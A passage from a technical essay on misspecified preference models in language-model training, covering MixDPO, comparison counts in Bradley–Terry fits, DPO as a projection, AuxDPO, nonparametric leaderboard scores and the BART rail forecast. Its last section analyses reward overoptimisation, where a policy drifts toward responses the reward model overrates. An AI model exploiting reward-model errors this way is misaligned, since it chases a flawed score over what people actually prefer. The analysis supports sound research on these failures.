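where h is again the log-ratio to the reference model. The temperature follows a lognormal or gamma distribution whose parameters the method learns along with the policy. It is always positive, so people differ in how strongly they prefer the better response but never in which response they prefer. As with annotators who differ only in noise, the averaging changes just the shape of the link, so MixDPO would put A ahead in the divided population, as DPO does.

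In the experiments, two small language models were trained on three datasets, with 425 test prompts for each. GPT-4-Turbo judged how often each model's answers were better than its answers before preference training.

| Dataset | Model | DPO | Lognormal | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM | Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment | Pythia-2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
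| Community Alignment | Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic HH | Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic HH | Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

The lognormal version did at least as well as DPO in every row, while the gamma version had both the largest gains and the largest losses. The results depend on the assumed distribution, as they did in mixed logit models of travel. Imai and colleagues also report that the variance of t fell fastest on Anthropic HH, and take this as a sign that its annotators are more alike. But the method uses no information about who made each comparison, so it cannot distinguish differences between people from noisier prompts or a different error distribution. Anthropic HH is also the dataset that mixes two sets of instructions. The average temperature changed during training while DPO's stayed at 0.1, so some of the differences in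 win rates may come from how far each policy moved from the reference model.

### Whether to count intensity

All the arguments for average utility assume that one person's logit unit is worth the same as another's. Choices cannot establish this because they reveal only the ratio of the utility gap to the size of the errors, as *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* argues about prompts. Suppose that the 40% who seem to prefer B by 4 units are more careful, with errors half as large as everyone else's. Their real preference is then only 2 units, and A, rather than B, has the higher average utility, by 0.4. Everyone would choose with the same probabilities in both cases, so even unlimited repeated comparisons could not distinguish them. Gölz and colleagues and Brodkey and colleagues rule this out by assuming the same g for everyone, and Shirali and colleagues by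 giving all types the same link.

Even if two people's errors were equal, so that they chose equally consistently, one might gain more wellbeing than the other from getting their way. Voting rules avoid comparing wellbeing between people. Majority rule uses only which response each person prefers, so it counts a mild dislike of reading about grants the same as an urgent need for one. The Borda count also uses how many other responses each person ranks below a given response, but that is a poor measure of how much the person cares.

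Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving strong preferences more weight would help the low-income students but give more influence to people with extreme views. Annotators could exploit either system. They can gain by misreporting their rankings under the Borda count, or by always giving the same answer under average utility, which makes their preferences appear very strong.

Shirali and colleagues accept that the choice of target is a social and political question, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. The comparisons can't supply that weight, so it has to come from elsewhere. In the Pell Grant example, the strongest reason to mention the grant is that it pays for college, which a developer can know without estimating anyone's utility. If the response can differ between users, the developer may not need to weigh one group's preferences against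 the other's, because giving A to the 60% who prefer it and B to the other 40% is best for both groups, however strongly each feels.

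## How the comparisons collected shape a misspecified fit

In the Cauchy example, the mix of observations changed what a misspecified logit estimated. In preference training, developers choose that mix when they decide which responses annotators compare and how often.

Let n_ab be the number of comparisons between options a and b, p_ab the true share of people who prefer a, and s the fitted scores. As the data grow, Bradley–Terry scores approach the pseudo-true values, which minimise

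Σ n_ab·KL(p_ab ‖ σ(s_a − s_b)), summing over all pairs.

If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, some set of scores makes every term zero, and those scores minimise the sum whatever the counts are. The comparisons only need to link all the options, directly or through other options, and the decision to collect them must not depend on their outcomes. If no scores make every term zero, improving the fit for one pair worsens it for another, and the counts determine how much each pair influences the fitted scores.

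Among the earlier options A, B and C, B beats A 60% of the time, C beats B 90% and C beats A 99%. The table shows what happens when annotators never compare one of the pairs.

| Pair left out | B's lead over A | C's lead over B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal counts) | 0.54 | 2.61 | 4.8 |
| A and C | 0.41 | 2.20 | 5.4 |
| B and C | 0.41 | 4.19 | 10.3 |
| A and B | 2.40 | 2.20 | 0.9 |
| *True utilities* | *1* | *2* | *2* |

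With only two pairs, the model fits the win rates perfectly, so no test of fit on those data could detect the wrong link. A developer would find the error only by collecting the missing comparison.

The number of options people choose from also affects the fit. In one set of simulations, Guggisberg gave the options random effects with a standard deviation of 2, which the fitted logit left out. Tastes were the same however many options people had, with a true coefficient of −2. With 1,000 people, the logit converged to −1.17 when they had two options, −1.40 when they had three and −1.65 when they had five.

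### A chain of small steps

Uneven comparisons can also reverse the order of two options. Under the same link, the better option wins 60% of the time at a gap of 1 and 90% at a gap of 2. In this example, A is 2 units better than X, and B is 3 units better than X. Annotators compare A with X directly. They never compare B with X, but they compare X with P, P with Q and Q with B, each at a gap of 1.

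The logit converts a 90% win rate into a gap of 2.20 and a 60% win rate into a gap of 0.405. A therefore scores 2.20 above X, and B scores three times 0.405, or 1.22, above X. Best-of-n would pick A over B, although 60% of people would prefer B in a direct comparison. If the reference model produces both equally often, the optimal policy at τ = 0.1 produces A about 18,000 times as often as B.

More comparisons of the same pairs would not identify the order of A and B, and neither would dropping the logistic assumption. Without that assumption, these data show only that A's lead over X is larger than one step, and different increasing links can make that lead larger or smaller than three steps.

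Comparing A with B directly helps. If annotators make this comparison as often as each of the others, A scores 1.71 and B scores 1.90. B moves ahead once the new comparison is about 44% as common as each of the others. Comparing every pair equally often would also put B first, because of the win-count property.

A chain of comparisons can also overstate a lead. Under the Cauchy link from the first example, an option that is 3 units better than X would score 2.17 in a direct comparison and 3.30 through a chain of three comparisons between options 1 unit apart. The direction of the bias depends on the true link, which the developer doesn't know.

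Chains of comparisons matter less in public leaderboards than in reward modelling. Sun and colleagues cite a chatbot arena with 130 language models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, in which each model took part in over 26,000 on average. Estimating a separate score for each of N options from random comparisons requires at least on the order of N log N comparisons. A reward-modelling dataset with N responses typically has only N/2, in isolated pairs. The network links these pairs by giving similar responses similar scores, so its score for a response depends on which kinds of response annotators compared, and how often.

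### DPO as a projection

The same sum explains one way DPO can fail even when the Bradley–Terry link is correct and the data are unlimited. DPO's derivation assumes that the network can represent any distribution over responses. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) studies what happens when it can't.

A policy π_θ with weights θ implies the reward

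r_θ(a) = τ log(π_θ(a)/π_ref(a)).

Changing the weights changes this reward, but there are far fewer weights than possible combinations of prompt and response, so most reward functions correspond to no setting of the weights. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO picks the r_θ that minimises

Σ n_ab·KL( σ(r(a) − r(b)) ‖ σ(r_θ(a) − r_θ(b)) ),

where r is the true reward. This is a projection of the true reward onto the set of rewards that the network can express, weighted by how often each comparison appears. If the true reward is in that set, DPO finds the right policy whatever the counts are.

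They show what can go wrong with three responses to one prompt, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. The policy has a single weight θ, and it produces the best, middle and worst responses in the proportions

e^(−θ) : e^θ : 1.

At θ = 0 the model is the reference model, which produces all three responses equally often. Raising θ makes the middle response more common and the best one rarer. Relative to the worst response, the implied rewards are −τθ for the best and τθ for the middle one. No θ can express the true rewards, because those are positive for both responses and the implied rewards can't both be positive.

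If most comparisons are between the middle and worst responses, DPO mainly fits how often the middle one wins, which is usually. It does this by raising θ, which also makes the best response less likely. This happens once that comparison is more than about 3.6 times as common as each of the other two. The table gives the results for τ = 1.

| Training | Best | Middle | Worst | Average true reward |
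|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, equal counts | 48% | 21% | 31% | 1.17 |
| DPO, ten times as many middle–worst comparisons | 21% | 47% | 32% | 0.90 |
| Two-stage training, either dataset | 66% | 9% | 25% | 1.42 |

In the third row, DPO ranks the middle response above the best one, and the average reward falls below the reference model's. The reference model produces every response often, so poor coverage is not the cause.

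Two-stage training avoids the problem here because the reward model can give each response its own score. Since the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the reward model learns the true reward gaps from either dataset. The developer then chooses the θ that best balances reward against the KL penalty, and the policy moves towards the best response. Exact optimisation can't reduce the average reward below the reference model's, because the developer could always keep that model. But Gopalan and colleagues assume that the first stage learns the reward accurately. A reward model is also a finite network, and if it can't express the true reward, its fit becomes a projection that depends on the comparison counts. Their result favours two-stage training only to the extent that a network can represent rewards more easily than the matching policy.

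This failure is different from a wrong link. In the chain example, each option had its own score, but the logistic curve converted win rates into the wrong gaps between scores. In the DPO example, the curve is right, but one weight controls two responses. The semiparametric learners that Kallus proposes don't solve DPO's problem, because they estimate the link but assume that the network can represent the optimal policy.

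### Adding offsets to DPO

The remedy that Gopalan and colleagues propose, AuxDPO, relies on a property of two-stage training. When τ is large, the policy stays close to the reference model, and two rewards lead to the same policy if the difference δ between them satisfies

Σ π_ref(a)·δ(a)·∇log π_ref(a) = 0, summing over all responses,

where the gradient is with respect to the weights. Under this condition, small changes to the weights don't change the average of δ, so adding δ to the reward gives the policy no reason to move.

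In the three-response example, the condition holds whenever δ is the same for the best and middle responses. We can therefore split the true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 into (0.5, −0.5, 0) and (1.5, 1.5, 0). The network can express the first part, and the second has no effect on the policy. AuxDPO adds a separate offset to the implied reward of each response, requires the offsets to satisfy the condition, and fits them jointly with the network's weights. The offsets account for the second part, so the fit is perfect and the counts no longer affect it.

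The result depends on how accurate the large-τ approximation is. At τ = 10, AuxDPO's θ is within about 5% of the value from two-stage training. At τ = 1, θ moves only half as far, and the model produces the best response 51% of the time instead of 66%.

AuxDPO also runs into difficulty with large networks, which have far more weights than the training data has responses. The responses' gradients will usually be linearly independent, so only offsets of zero satisfy the condition exactly, and AuxDPO would then be the same as DPO. The version used for large models imposes the condition loosely within each batch and keeps the offsets from shrinking to zero, so the paper's theorem doesn't cover it.

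That version nevertheless did well in their experiments. They trained three models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and measured how often each scored the correct or preferred answer above a rejected one. AuxDPO beat DPO in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training data. They also checked the answers Llama-3.1-8B generated on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Its accuracy was 25.4% before preference training. After training on UltraFeedback, it was 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. After training on the benchmark's own questions, it was 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

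They also report a larger advantage when they trained only a small part of the network. Their theory would predict this, since fewer weights can express fewer rewards. Varying how often each comparison appeared would test the theory more directly, but they did not do this. The offsets could also have helped for another reason, such as absorbing noise in the labels.

### Scores that do not assume a model

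An alternative is to choose a score that has a definite meaning whether or not the Bradley–Terry model is true. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, do this for leaderboards. Let p_jk(x) be the probability that people prefer language model j's answer to model k's on prompt x. Their scores have the form

θ = E[F(p(x))],

where F is a function that the analyst chooses, and the average runs over prompts. They consider three versions:

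- The Borda score is a model's average chance of beating the others.
- The Bradley–Terry projection averages log-odds instead. With K models, the score of j is (1/K)·Σ log(p_jk/(1 − p_jk)), summing over the other models. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, this equals the usual score.
- Rank centrality imagines someone who keeps switching between models, and is more likely to switch to a model that people prefer to the current one. The score is the share of time spent on each model in the long run.

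None of these definitions depends on how many times two models are compared. In the example with A, B and C, the Bradley–Terry projection always puts B 1.07 above A and C 2.86 above B, even if annotators compare one pair a hundred times as often as another. The second gap is 2.7 times the first, but in the true utilities it is twice the first. The score therefore means the same thing regardless of the comparison counts, but it doesn't recover the utilities when the link is wrong. The scores can also change when the mix of prompts changes or a new model joins the leaderboard.

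To estimate a score, the analyst could train a classifier to predict the probabilities and put its predictions into F. But errors in the classifier would then carry over to the score. Frauen and colleagues correct for this with the actual comparisons. For each prompt, their estimator computes

F(p̂(x)) + Σ (J_jk/c_jk(x))·(y_jk − p̂_jk(x)), summing over the pairs that people compared,

and averages the result over prompts. Here p̂ is the predicted probability, y_jk is 1 if j won and 0 if it lost, J_jk measures how strongly that probability affects the score, and c_jk(x) is the chance that the dataset includes the comparison.

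For example, suppose the classifier predicts that j beats k 70% of the time, the truth is 60%, and people compared the two on 100 of 1,000 prompts. In those 100 cases, the prediction is too high by 10 percentage points on average. Each case had a one in ten chance of being included, so it counts ten times, and the correction lowers the estimated win rate to 60%. Ruud's reweighting also changes the mix of observations, but its purpose is to make a wrong model give the right ratios.

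In simulations with 1,000 prompts, 95% confidence intervals for the Borda score contained the true value in 94% of samples with the correction and 17% without it. For the Bradley–Terry projection, the figures were 90% and 9%. When the Bradley–Terry model was true, the corrected projection was less accurate than an estimator that assumed the model, but it was more accurate when the model was false.

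They also applied the method to 20 language models and 32,980 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The three scores gave rankings broadly similar to the published one, and the Bradley–Terry projection differed from it the most. No true ranking is available, so the results show only that the choice of score can change the order.

Because the target is fixed, an analyst can choose comparisons purely to estimate it precisely. Frauen and colleagues derive a rule that favours pairs on which people disagree, pairs that strongly affect the scores, and comparisons that cost little to collect. In their simulations, the rule reduced the mean squared error of Borda scores from 0.141 to 0.130 hundredths, but this difference is well within the margin of error.

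The method works only if every relevant pair has some chance of appearing. If a pair is very rare, its few comparisons get very large weights, and if it never appears, the correction cannot be computed. In the chain example, the Borda scores of A and B depend partly on how often each would beat the other, but the data contain no comparisons between A and B.

### Forecasting a new railway

The best-known test of a parametric model's predictions outside its data came from BART, the rail system of the San Francisco Bay Area. Before BART opened, McFadden's team fitted a logit to commuters' choices between driving alone, carpooling and taking the bus, and used the model to forecast how many would take the train. McFadden reports in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* (2002) that the official forecast was about 15% of work trips and the team's was 6.3%. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2%.

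The model's full forecast was much less accurate. *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models* (Train, 1977) compares the model's predictions with what a sample of commuters did after BART opened.

| Way of commuting | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to BART | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| Bus to BART | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Drive to BART | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| All BART | 12.3% | 6.8% |
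| All BART, with walking to it excluded | 6.3% | 6.2% |

The famous figures match the last row. Train got them by excluding the four people in the sample who walked to BART and removing that option from everyone else's choices. McFadden's figures for driving, carpooling and buses also match this restricted comparison. The full model predicted nearly twice the actual BART share, though it came closer than the official forecast.

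McFadden concedes that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons" and had overestimated people's willingness to walk to public transport. In a 2001 passage quoted in *Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I*, McFadden wrote, "We were lucky to be so accurate, given the standard errors". BART's own planners also overestimated, forecasting a total of 258,500 riders in 1975 when the actual number was 131,400, according to ACCESS Magazine (2016).

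Train found that independence of irrelevant alternatives, which the team had relied on to add BART to the choices, was probably not the main cause of the logit's error. The logit overpredicted total public transport use by 37%, and two models without that property still overpredicted it by 35% and 22%. A more important problem was that the team had no data on BART's qualities beyond times and costs, so it assumed that walking to BART was otherwise like walking to a bus. When Train fitted the model to choices made after the opening, walking to BART was significantly less attractive than the team had assumed. The data also understated walking times to bus stops, because they came from a plan for 1980 that included bus lines nobody had built. Train called these conclusions tentative.

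### Policies that leave the data

The same problem arises whenever a reward model scores a response unlike those that annotators compared. BART's planners had chosen the route and the stations without consulting McFadden's model, but training can push a language model toward responses that the reward model overrates, as Liu and colleagues warn.

Suppose every response has the same true reward. The reward model scores familiar responses correctly, but its errors on unfamiliar ones are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s. The optimal KL-regularised policy multiplies the probability of each response by e^(error/τ), up to a common factor. Averaged over the unfamiliar responses, that multiplier is

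E[e^(error/τ)] = e^(s²/(2τ²)).

With s = 0.3 and τ = 0.1, this factor is about 90. If 1% of the reference model's responses are unfamiliar, 48% of the new policy's responses will be. The reward model overestimates the reward of these responses by 0.9 on average, although it was right on average before the policy began to favour the responses it overrated. With s = 0.5, nearly all of the policy's responses would be unfamiliar.

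The KL penalty limits this shift, but a larger τ reduces real gains as well as errors. Best-of-n also fails to separate the two. If 100 candidates are equally good and the errors are independent, the winner's score is too high by about 2.5 standard deviations of the error on average.

Train could measure the error in the BART forecast because the researchers surveyed commuters again after the line opened. A developer can likewise ask annotators to compare responses from the new policy and refit the reward model with those comparisons included. This gives the new responses weight in the fit, so even a misspecified model becomes more accurate for the responses the policy now produces. Training on the revised reward moves the policy again, possibly towards responses that nobody has compared.
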